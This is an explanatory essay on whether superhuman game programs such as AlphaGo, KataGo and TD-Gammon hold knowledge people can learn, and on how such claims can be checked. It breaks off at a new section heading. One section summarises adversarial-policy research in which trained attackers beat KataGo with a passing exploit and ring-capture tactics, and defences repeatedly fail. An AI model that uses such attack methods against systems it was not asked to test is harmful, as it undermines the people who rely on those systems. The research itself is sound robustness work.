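# Does superhuman game-playing AI know things that people can learn, and how can such claims be checked?

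## The machines, the belief about them, and the five claims it contains

AlphaGo, AlphaZero and KataGo are computer programs that play the board game Go better than any person. AlphaZero also plays chess and shogi, a Japanese game related to chess. Google's artificial intelligence company DeepMind built AlphaGo and AlphaZero. KataGo is free, open-source software. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. In 2017 an improved version beat Ke Jie of China, then ranked first in the world, by three games to none.

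Such programs are usually called "superhuman", meaning that they are stronger than the best human players in ordinary match play. They may still miss the right move in some positions.

Many players and researchers also believe that these programs contain knowledge about the games that people lack and could acquire by studying the programs. Match results cannot settle this, because a program might win by checking more possibilities than a person has time for. In that case, people could learn little from it beyond a list of answers. Judging the belief requires some understanding of how the programs choose a move. It also requires splitting the belief into claims that can be checked against evidence one at a time.

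### The two games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a stone, or a connected group of stones, by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, and players count the margin in points. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White gets compensation points, called komi; 7.5 is about fair. A weaker player may start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. Players number the lines of the grid from the edge inwards, and much traditional advice is about which line to play on. Another large part of traditional learning is joseki, opening sequences that generations of players have worked out and memorised.

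Chess is played on a board of 64 squares. Each player starts with sixteen pieces of six types, and each type moves differently. A player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape. Many games between strong players end in a draw. The "kingside" is the half of the board where the kings start, and the "queenside" is the other half. The notation Qc1 means that the queen moves to the square c1.

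### How the programs choose a move

In principle, a computer could play either game perfectly by checking every possible sequence of moves to the end. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that a Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves. Their figures for chess are 35 and 80. That makes roughly 10^360 sequences for Go and 10^123 for chess, far too many for any machine to check. Their program, AlphaGo, uses two neural networks to reduce the number of sequences it has to check. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose internal settings a computer adjusts little by little until the outputs fit a set of training examples.

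The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, so that the program can ignore most moves. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from human games on an internet Go server, after which it picked the human's move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen. The team then improved a copy by self-play, having it play earlier versions of itself and making the winning side's moves more probable. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so that the program does not have to play every line to the end. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game.

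A tree search then combines the two. Its full name is Monte Carlo tree search, and it works by repeated walks into the future of the game:

1. Starting from the position on the board, the program steps from move to move. At each step it takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers: the average result of earlier walks through that move, and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the probability from the policy network and N is the number of earlier visits.
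2. On reaching a position that it has not yet examined, the program evaluates it with the value network. The 2016 version also played the game out quickly to the end and averaged the two verdicts.
3. It adds the verdict to the running average of every move along the path.
4. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

Because of the bonus, the search can still end up choosing a move to which the policy network gave a low probability. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 30% and another a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the two have equal average results. The likely move's bonus shrinks with each visit, and after about 3,000 visits it is as small as the bonus of the unlikely move, which has not yet been visited. The search then tries the unlikely move, and returns to it if the value network gives the resulting positions high values.

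AlphaGo guided its search with the policy network trained on human moves. Silver and colleagues found that this network worked better in the search than a stronger copy trained further through self-play, presumably because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

In AlphaGo's generation, the networks alone reached amateur strength, and only networks combined with search could challenge professionals. Without search, the self-play policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ranked as a good amateur. With search, AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and a larger version beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0.

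Later programs did not train on human games. Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's co-founder, recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo Zero started from random play. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, starting with only the rules. In both programs, a single network produces the move probabilities and estimates who will win. Training shifts those probabilities towards the moves that the search ranked highest, so a move that the search finds slowly in one round can become the network's first guess in the next.

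KataGo belongs to the same family. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in an August 2026 interview in *Go Lives*, that David Wu is KataGo's lead developer and that volunteers donate the computing power for its training. KataGo estimates the margin in points as well as the probability of winning. Morse says this makes it more useful for study than any program before it, since people also judge a Go game by counting points. KataGo learns mainly from self-play, but contributors also look for positions it misjudges and train it on those.

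Playing strength, for people and programs alike, comes as an Elo rating. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If one player stands d points above another, the expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a rating difference of 75 points, 10^(−75/400) is about 0.65, and 1 divided by 1.65 is about 0.6, so the stronger player should score about 60 points in 100 games. A rating gap of 230 points raises the expected score to 79%. The formula can also convert a score into a rating gap. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) reports that AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Ke Jie by 89 games to 11. That score corresponds to a gap of about 360 points, so the earlier version still had a great deal wrong with its play, even though it had won every game against the best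 human player.

### Move 37 and what people made of it

The founding story of the belief that the machines know more than people is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee, on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo, playing black, placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone. Go players call this a shoulder hit and use it to press an opponent's stone down towards the edge. They normally play it closer to the edge. A shoulder hit on the fifth line lets the opponent take solid territory along the edge, and players were traditionally taught that this gives away too much.

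Michael Redmond, a professional player and one of the English-language commentators, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, apparently assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. A Go player recalls the scene in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37*. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Fan Hui, who was watching, told *Wired*, "It's not a human move." *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) reproduces the passage, which adds that the commentators could not begin to evaluate the move. Lee resigned after 211 moves, according to RealKM's *How Google’s AlphaGo beat a Go world champion*.

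Google wrote just after the match that, according to its data, there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. In the same statement, it gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. Popular retellings usually leave out the figure for Lee's move.

Larger claims followed. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* heads its account of the match with Lee's remark, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," and also says that move 37 "upended centuries of traditional wisdom". *Wired* called it the moment AlphaGo "proved it understands", but immediately added "or at least appears to", as quoted in The Loop's *What the AI behind AlphaGo can teach us about being human* (2017). Ke Jie made the strongest claim among the players. In Gobet and Sala's version, he said that after thousands of years of human effort, "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". David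 Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, said that AlphaGo Zero "is able to create knowledge itself", in a news report preserved by News Sniffer.

Researchers started from this idea. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) write that it is "widely believed" that the program has encoded new knowledge about Go beyond that of human players. They also warn that Go is complicated enough to produce "specious" explanations, which would mislead the people they are meant to teach. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) cite move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only machines have.

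Responsible Intelligent Systems' *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), a blog post from Utrecht University, objected early on that whatever knowledge the program had derived was "entirely implicit", that the program could not communicate it, and that people could get at it only by playing against the program. This is a serious objection to the claim that people can describe and learn what lies behind AlphaGo's moves, but it doesn't address whether the moves are good or new. Enthusiasts and sceptics were often arguing about different claims.

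### Where superhuman strength can come from

Schut and colleagues write that a machine's superhuman ability could come from sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, or knowledge that people do not have.

Computing power is the least mysterious. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) observe in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the same work, that early chess programs used human ideas about what makes a position good, and that their strength came from examining vastly more variations than a person can. They count Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, as the start of superhuman chess. A student of such a program can learn that a certain move wins, but the reason may be just a long list of variations that all turn out well.

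New reasoning over existing knowledge is a different case, and Morse gives an example from Go openings in the interview with Lantz. Human players used to follow joseki through to the end. KataGo often breaks one off part-way, plays elsewhere, and returns later or not at all, depending on the rest of the board. Every sequence was already in the textbooks, but the choice of when to stop was new. Ideas that people lack altogether would be harder to recognise, because people have no words for them and will tend to describe them as variants of something familiar.

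Schut and colleagues use the term "superhuman knowledge" for both new reasoning and new ideas. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero and teach it to grandmasters. But it makes the standard easier to meet, because a program that combines two textbook ideas in an unusual place counts as having superhuman knowledge.

Two well-placed observers think modern Go programs are stronger at judging positions than at calculating, contrary to the general assumption that computers win by calculation. KataGo's main developer, writing in *What was so great about Move 37*, describes the programs as "fantastically good" at judging positions in which many moves are plausible and the differences between them are small. They are weakest in long, forcing sequences where one misstep loses everything, and professionals still sometimes outcalculate them there. Morse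 saw the same pattern in July 2026, when Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. Shin had two handicap stones, worth about 18.5 points, and KataGo ran without its special settings for handicap games. Morse thought Shin calculated better in all three games, while KataGo was far better at telling which of two good-looking outcomes was worth more. These are expert impressions, not measurements, and KataGo's judgment in play always comes from its network and search together. Still, if the impressions are right, calculation alone does not explain the programs' advantage over people, and the networks may contain something worth learning.

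Schut and colleagues describe what that something might be by drawing two overlapping circles, H for what humans know and M for what machines know. Both know what is in the overlap, only machines know the rest of M, and only humans know the rest of H.

Human players also know some things the programs don't, which people tend to leave out of the discussion. Lee's move 78 exposed what Hassabis called "knowledge gaps" in AlphaGo, according to a 2017 news report that TechYes reposted. Morse says that Shin, commenting on his own championship games, has sometimes called a KataGo recommendation an error.

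Both circles are also loosely defined. In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues use "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably, "roughly speaking". But a network can represent things that are useless or false, so something found only in the machine's circle might as easily be a quirk of training as a discovery. H could mean everything in the published literature, everything that some living professional would think of, or everything that professionals could work out given a week. A move missing from the literature may still be one that professionals could work out in a week.

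### The five claims

When somebody says that a program knows something about the game that people could learn, they are making at least five claims: (1) the knowledge is correct; (2) it is stored in the network rather than worked out afresh by the search; (3) it is new to humans; (4) somebody has described it faithfully, meaning that the description matches what the network computes, whether or not it sounds sensible; and (5) people can learn it. None of these requires the program to understand anything the way a person does, so we can set aside the dispute over whether AlphaGo "proved it understands".

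| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Deeper analysis by a stronger program agrees; in chess endings with few pieces, a tablebase (a complete table of perfect play) agrees | An opponent has a reply that refutes the idea, or an ordinary alternative does better |
| Stored in the network | The network favours the move before any search; a probe (a simple model trained to read a named concept off the network's internal numbers) finds the idea there | The preference appears only after the search has run |
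| New to humans | A search of game records and books, and questions to strong players, turn up no earlier case | An older game or text contains the same idea |
| Faithfully described | The description predicts how the network's output changes when somebody alters the position | The feature named in the description disappears and the output stays the same |
| Learnable | People who study the idea do better in unfamiliar positions than similar people who studied something else | They improve only on the positions they studied, or do not improve |

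Any of these claims can be true while another is false. A tablebase is correct in every position it covers, but it has no network to store knowledge in. Go programs, on the other hand, often have networks that store wrong ideas as firmly as good ones. KataGo's developer writes that the move its network first favors is frequently a tactical blunder, which the search then filters out.

Whether knowledge is new is also independent of whether it is correct or stored in the network. In three days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people had taken thousands of years to learn about Go, before inventing better moves, according to a Guardian report in the South China Morning Post. The rediscovered knowledge was correct and stored in the network, but Go players already had it. A beginner's blunder, on the other hand, may be new because nobody has played such a bad move in that position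 before.

An accurate description of a network doesn't always help people play better, and people can learn from the network without one. A complete printout of the network's settings would describe it perfectly, but reading it wouldn't improve anyone's play. Morse learns from KataGo without any such description. He forms a theory, tries a move, sees how many points the estimate rises or falls, and revises the theory. A teacher's explanation of why a move works may help students find similar moves even if the network computes something entirely different. A student who learns a mistake from an accurate description of it will play worse.

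### How far move 37 supports each claim

Whether move 37 was correct is disputed. Hassabis calls it "decisive" and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. KataGo's developer writes that stronger modern programs' evaluations hardly change through move 37 and the few moves after it, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other moves that were about equally good. These programs are related to AlphaGo and could share its weaknesses, so their analysis isn't conclusive. But they are stronger than the 2016 version, and they evaluate the move separately from the rest of the game, which is better evidence than a win 174 moves later. Move 37 was probably one of several good moves in the position.

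It is harder to say whether AlphaGo's network stored the idea. If the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from the policy network trained on human games, as the published design suggests, then that network gave the move almost no support and the search had to find it. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, asks whether the search might never have sampled a move with so low a starting probability. But the search could only have come to prefer the move because the positions that followed scored well, and with no sharp tactics to resolve, those scores must have rested largely on judgment. The knowledge may therefore have been in the value network but not the policy network. A recent KataGo network gives the move about 25% before any search, according to its developer, so how much a program relies on search to find the move can vary.

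The 1 in 10,000 figure for move 37 is weaker evidence of novelty than it seems. It is a model's estimate of how often people would choose that particular move. Suppose that 200 of the 250 legal moves in a position each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The chance that a human picks any of them is then 2%, or about once in fifty turns. On that assumption, people play "1 in 10,000" moves in nearly every long game, and most of them are mistakes. Lee's move 78 had the same estimated probability. According to RealKM, professionals had not played move 37 in such a position before, but by the 37th move most games have reached a position that no earlier game contains. The shoulder hit itself was an old shape. KataGo's developer says professionals lacked the intuition that this exchange could be good in this kind of position, and he places the move on a continuum with the surprises that a top professional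 can spring on a strong amateur. This makes move 37 closer to a new use of a known idea than to an idea that humans had no name for.

Nobody has given a plausibly faithful description of the move. Hassabis cites "incredible foresight", which praises the result but doesn't predict what the network would do if the stones were placed differently. KataGo's developer doubts that a useful verbal explanation is possible, because the choice comes down to a fuzzy overall preference for some positions over others. He suspects that any explanation in words would only stop people from asking.

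Professional openings have changed a good deal since 2016, but that change has many causes and can't be credited to move 37 alone. Testing whether people have learned from the move would require many positions. The person who started the discussion of move 37, a newcomer to Go, described a test in which someone looks at a series of superficially similar boards, identifies those where a play like move 37 would be a good idea, points to the exact spot, and explains why. The newcomer offered $50, perhaps $100, for an explanation that would make this possible, and was ready to study it for up to eight hours. People replied with history, opinions and a good deal of doubt about the question, but nobody provided such an explanation.

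## Checking that the machine is right

Even a superhuman program can play bad moves, so anyone checking a particular move or idea has to compare it with something more reliable than the program's own first estimate. The table lists five ways to do this, from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or complete solution | The result of perfect play | Positions that the proof did not need to cover |
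| Tablebase | The result and the best moves in every position it covers | Positions with more pieces, and why a move is best |
| Much deeper search | Whether a move fails to a reply within the search's reach | Errors of judgment that the search takes over from the network |
| Agreement of independently trained engines | Whether an opinion is a quirk of one training run | Errors that the shared training method produces |
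| Results in play | Whether a whole way of playing beats certain opponents | Which moves deserve the credit, and what other opponents would do |

Complete solutions are rare. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The proof covers the starting position and enough continuations to establish the result, so many checkers positions have no proven value. Nobody has solved chess or Go on the full board.

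Game results are hard to interpret, although they are easy to get. For instance, when Shin Jinseo beat KataGo in 2026, one could not tell from the score alone which of KataGo's judgments were wrong.

### Tablebases and the two bishops

A tablebase covers every legal arrangement of a few chosen chess pieces, with either side to move. A computer builds it by working backwards from finished games:

1. It lists all the positions and marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
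2. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a full round marks nothing new. Neither side can force a win in the positions that remain, so they are draws.

The computer also records how long each win takes, assuming the winner plays the fastest win and the loser delays it as long as possible. After a capture, the computer looks up the result in a smaller table it built earlier.

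This procedure involves no judgment, so its results are certain unless the program has an error, which somebody can catch by building the table again with different software. But the tables quickly become too large to build as pieces are added. Five pieces can stand on 64 squares in at most 64^5 ways, about 1.1 billion, and each further piece multiplies that number by up to 64. By 2005 there were tables for all endings with up to six pieces, including the kings, and seven-piece tables followed, still far short of the 32 pieces on a full board.

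Tablebases have overturned some accepted theory. The best-known case is the ending with a king and two bishops against a king and knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position with the king and knight close together near a corner. For more than a century, players regarded the ending as a draw if the defender could reach this position. In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, computed the table and found that the bishops win, except in a few positions where the defender can draw immediately. The bishops can break up the Kling and Horwitz position too, but winning the knight may take as many as 66 moves.

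Under tournament rules, however, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Thompson's table leaves out that rule, so it is correct only for chess played without it, and some of its wins are draws under tournament rules.

Thompson's table gave the best move in any position of this ending, but not the reason for it. John Roycroft, a British endgame specialist, set out to learn the ending from the table. In *Ideas on Knowledge Synthesis Stemming from the KBBKN Endgame*, Michie and Bratko (1987) used this ending as a starting point for the more general problem of turning a machine's answers into knowledge people can use. (KBBKN is shorthand for the pieces involved.) Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, also argued that a learning program should be able to teach people what it has learned.

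Others worked on having computers derive rules from examples of endgame positions. Alen Shapiro writes in his thesis that earlier attempts tended to produce rules that were "opaque to the user". His remedy, structured induction, was to divide the problem into smaller questions that made sense to a chess expert. The computer then found a rule for each question from examples the expert supplied. The resulting rules were readable and classified endgame positions correctly. But a player who can use a rule to determine whether a position is won may still not know how to win it. In the 1990s the English grandmaster John Nunn instead worked through more than twenty of Thompson's endings himself and explained them in three books.

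An earlier episode suggests that a strong player can learn from a tablebase without any rules from a computer. In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook, which players considered a standard win. His opponent was Belle, a chess machine that defended using a tablebase. Browne could have won within 31 moves, but after 45 he realised that he would not win within the fifty moves allowed. He studied the ending, tried again later that month from a different position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

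Some endgame tables may contain nothing short enough for a person to learn. With a queen and knight against a rook, bishop and knight, checkmate can take up to 545 moves. Every one of those moves is correct, but a few ideas may not be enough to explain them.

### TD-Gammon and the backgammon opening

Tablebases cover only a small part of most games. Backgammon players can instead check a move with a rollout, in which a program plays the position to the end thousands of times and averages the results.

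In backgammon, two players move their checkers in opposite directions around a track of 24 spaces, according to the roll of two dice. A player who lands on a single enemy checker "hits" it and sends it back to the start. The winner is the first to take all their checkers off the board. A win counts double (a gammon) if the loser has not taken any off, and in rare cases triple (a backgammon). The equity of a position is the number of points a player wins from it on average.

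*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. After each move, training shifted the network's estimate of the result from the previous position towards its estimate from the new one. At the end of the game, it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. Over hundreds of thousands of games, this gradually carried information about results back to earlier positions.

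TD-Gammon was not superhuman when it began to change how people played. In 1991 its first version lost 13 points in 51 games against three leading players, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. So a program can evidently be right about a position that stronger players misjudge.

TD-Gammon's main influence was on the opening. For about thirty years, nearly all experts who started with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 used the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, which is called slotting. The checker stands alone and the opponent may well hit it, but if it survives, the player can quickly build a strong blockade. In 1992 Robertie published a rollout analysis by TD-Gammon in which slotting did worse than splitting, which means using the 1 to separate the two checkers furthest from home. A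 few top players tried splitting and had some notable tournament successes, and others followed. By 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

A rollout is a better check than the network's immediate estimate because the scores come from finished games. The network still chooses the moves, but it can choose well even when its estimates are inaccurate. Tesauro reports that TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, while choosing between good moves often requires much finer distinctions. The candidate moves in a position lead to similar positions, and the network's errors on these were similar, so it still tended to rank the moves correctly.

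### How many rollouts are enough

The dice make any single game nearly worthless as evidence, and even a long rollout can pick the wrong move if two moves are close. Derryberry (2002), in *Sample Size and Computer Roll-Outs*, works out how many games it takes to tell them apart. He assumes that each player wins a backgammon in 1% of games, a gammon in 13% and a single game in 36%. The average result is then zero, and the variance of one game, the average of the squared result, is

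2 × (0.01 × 3² + 0.13 × 2² + 0.36 × 1²) = 1.94.

If a program plays n games after each of two moves, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2 × 1.94 / n). By the usual convention, an observed difference d counts as evidence if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, which luck alone would produce only one time in twenty. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives a simple rule:

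n × d² > 15.

Some disputes are easy to settle by this standard. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon rated a different play higher, and its rollout put that play ahead by nearly 0.1 points. About 1,500 games per move are enough to settle which play is better when the gap is 0.1 points.

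Opening moves are much closer in value. *Rollouts of Opening Moves*, a 2006 collection of results, took more than seven months of computing with GNU Backgammon, a later and freely available program. The last column of the table applies Derryberry's rule to the resulting gaps in value.

| Opening roll | Equity after splitting | Equity after slotting | Better move, and by how much | Plain games needed per move |
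|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | +0.0045 | +0.0088 | Slotting, 0.0043 | about 810,000 |
| 4-1 | +0.0024 | −0.0063 | Splitting, 0.0087 | about 200,000 |
| 5-1 | +0.0056 | −0.0031 | Splitting, 0.0087 | about 200,000 |

The 2006 rollouts used only 46,656 games per move, but with variance reduction. As the GNU Backgammon manual explains, the program estimates the equity before and after a dice roll, treats the change as luck and subtracts it from the result. This brought the standard error of each average below 0.001. Without variance reduction, the standard error would have been √(1.94 / 46,656), or about 0.0065, and reducing it to 0.001 would have taken nearly two million games.

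TD-Gammon's preference therefore holds up for 4-1 and 5-1. For 2-1, players who followed it seem to have given up the slightly better move. Rollouts at the time usually ran to several thousand games, and a plain rollout of 5,000 games can only detect gaps larger than about 0.055. If Robertie's analysis was a plain rollout of about that size, it could not have shown which move was better for any of the three rolls. The tournament successes that persuaded players were even weaker evidence, because players use any one opening in far fewer than 200,000 tournament games.

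Another program, eXtreme Gammon, supports the later verdict on 2-1. Its *Opening at 4 away* puts slotting ahead by 0.0087 when the players need four and five more points to win the match. When they need two and three, the lead shrinks to 0.0023, with only 93.5% confidence that slotting is better. The match score can even change which play is better. If one game decides the match, gammons have no extra value, and in the 2006 results slotting becomes the better choice for 4-1, with 50.00% wins compared with 49.84%.

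Playing more games reduces the effect of luck but not of the program's own mistakes. GNU Backgammon's *Introduction to rollouts* warns that results from the program playing itself may not match those of perfect play. If the program regularly mishandles the positions that arise after slotting, the result of a million games will be precise but wrong. But Tesauro reports that, in practice, even programs of intermediate strength gave trustworthy rollouts in most ordinary positions, though they were less reliable on when to double the stakes.

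### The circular groups that KataGo misjudges

The dice expose a backgammon program to a wide range of positions in training, however well it plays. Tesauro warned that in games without dice, a program that trains against itself could explore only a narrow range and "develop some horrible strategy" that still gave consistent results in self-play. Researchers had already seen such problems in checkers and Go, and nearly three decades later they found one in KataGo.

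Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When this attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary program would assume that its opponent plays as it does. The researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

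The first successful attack exploited a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer games. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

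They trained a new attacker against this protected version, and it found a weakness in the play itself. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the group.

This second attacker won all 1,000 of its games against ordinary KataGo playing without search. With 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one pass of the tree search), KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker still won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It won 82% when KataGo used one million visits, and 72% at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The last two figures come from 50 games each and could be off by ten points or so, but the weakness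 clearly survives a very deep search.

The attacker is a poor Go player that loses even to novices. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and then used the same attack, without help from a computer, to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of his games on a public Go server. He won even after giving the program nine handicap stones, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other people later repeated the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

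Anyone relying on the checks in the lower rows of the table would have concluded that KataGo was right about these rings. It had beaten everybody, and professionals had used it for analysis since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had noticed the problem. Searching deeper usually didn't reveal the danger in time. Comparing KataGo with another strong engine might not have helped either, since several others had the same weakness. The attacker itself won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but people who understood the idea could adapt it.

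Yet Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that it is easy to tell novices how to defend against the attack. So a superhuman player can be badly wrong about something a beginner can quickly learn to see. Anyone who took KataGo's confidence in its rings for knowledge beyond human understanding would have learned a mistake.

The mistake also seems to be in the network itself. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or left it broken. In one layer of the network, a few groups of activations (numbers the network computes internally) differed greatly between the two positions. Training KataGo to resist the attack changed the same groups.

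Training KataGo to resist one attacker is fairly easy. In December 2022 its developers began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 of its games against a new version that used only 32 visits. But after more training, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

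Tseng and colleagues tested three broader defences, and new attackers got through all of them:

- **More training on known ring positions.** An attacker won 56% of its games against KataGo's network from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. A different attacker beat the network from December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 visits. It did not use rings at all: it induced KataGo to give away two stones in a situation where the rule against repeating positions prevented KataGo from taking back.
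- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained attacker and defender in turn. The final defender usually beat the earlier attackers, but a fresh one won 81% of games at 512 visits, after using less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender.
- **A different kind of network.** They trained a Go program of professional strength on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's network. Ring attacks beat it too.

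The third result makes it unlikely that KataGo's network design is the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays its equal may never see a ring attacked properly, and so never has to learn that rings can die. The defences did help, since attacks on the newer networks took more effort and succeeded less often at high visit counts. But each variation of the ring was still a new problem for the networks, although human players handled the new rings easily.

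### AlphaTensor and answers that check themselves

These difficulties don't arise when a program's result can be checked without trusting the program. AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero that DeepMind presented in 2022, searches for faster ways to multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Computers multiply matrices constantly, for example in graphics and neural networks.

The usual method for two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, at the cost of more additions. Write a₁₁, a₁₂ for the top row of the first matrix and b₁₂, b₂₂ for the right-hand column of the second. The top right entry of the answer should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's method obtains it by adding two of his seven products:

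a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

Multiplying out the brackets gives a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving the correct entry. Checking the other three entries in the same way proves that the method works for all numbers, and the proof doesn't require knowing how Strassen thought of it.

DeepMind turned the search for such methods into a single-player game. The position is a three-dimensional table of numbers that encodes the whole multiplication task. Each move subtracts another table that corresponds to a single multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain. The list of moves is the method, so a game with fewer moves gives a faster method.

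Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices in 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a way to do it in 47, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, it reduced the count for multiplying a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 one from 80 to 76. A short computer program can confirm each result by expanding the formulas, even if AlphaTensor's network has weaknesses.

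People could also build on the results. For 5-by-5 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, AlphaTensor had reduced the number of multiplications from 98 to 96. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer in Linz, Austria, transformed AlphaTensor's method into one that needs only 95.

AlphaTensor's method with 96 multiplications was correct, but their improvement showed that it was not the best possible. Expanding the formulas can confirm that a method is correct, but not that no better one exists. A method with fewer multiplications is also not guaranteed to run faster, since additions and memory access take time too. In Go and chess, people usually want to check that a move is at least as good as any other. That claim covers every alternative and every reply, so reading the program's answer cannot confirm it.

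### Numbers read off Go engines

Estimates from Go engines are among the hardest outputs to check. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2022), in *The Cost of Passing*, use KataGo to measure how urgent it is to move in a given position. They take KataGo's estimate of the final score, add a pass, and ask for a new estimate. The cost of passing is the difference:

cost of passing = estimated lead before moving − estimated lead after passing.

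If KataGo predicts that a player will win by 5 points, for example, but lose by 4 after passing, the pass loses 9 points. On an empty board, a pass loses about 12 points, somewhat more than the 10 points at which players traditionally valued a handicap stone. The loss is usually between 13 and 10 points in the opening and between 12 and 7 in the middle of the game. Once it drops below 7, the endgame has normally begun. The loss rises well above this gradual decline during fights, and when one player makes a threat, it does so only for the other player.

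Results from human games give some support to KataGo's figure for the empty board. A pass takes the turn away from one player and gives it to the other, so having the turn should be worth half the points lost by passing, or about 6 points. Japanese Go organisations set komi, White's compensation for moving second, at nearly the same number. They raised it over the decades to 6.5 points because Black kept winning too often.

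No such comparison exists for the thousands of positions that arise later in a game. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen used two KataGo networks of different sizes, but both came from the same training run. Agreement between them could rule out a quirk of one network's size, but hardly an error from their shared training. An engine that another team had trained from scratch would be a better check, especially if it had learned by some method other than self-play, because Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo were trained separately and still shared KataGo's trouble with rings. A pass in the middle of a fight is also rare in KataGo's own games, so its estimates for such positions may be less reliable than usual.

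The numbers are probably good enough for comparing ordinary positions, because a systematic error of a point or two would affect most of them alike, much as TD-Gammon's errors cancelled out between similar moves. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also propose using the number of points a player would lose by passing as a danger signal for beginners, who often fail to notice that a group needs defending. That should work well in most games, but if the group is one of the rings that KataGo misjudges, the signal will probably stay low until the stones are already lost.

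## Checking that the knowledge is new to humans

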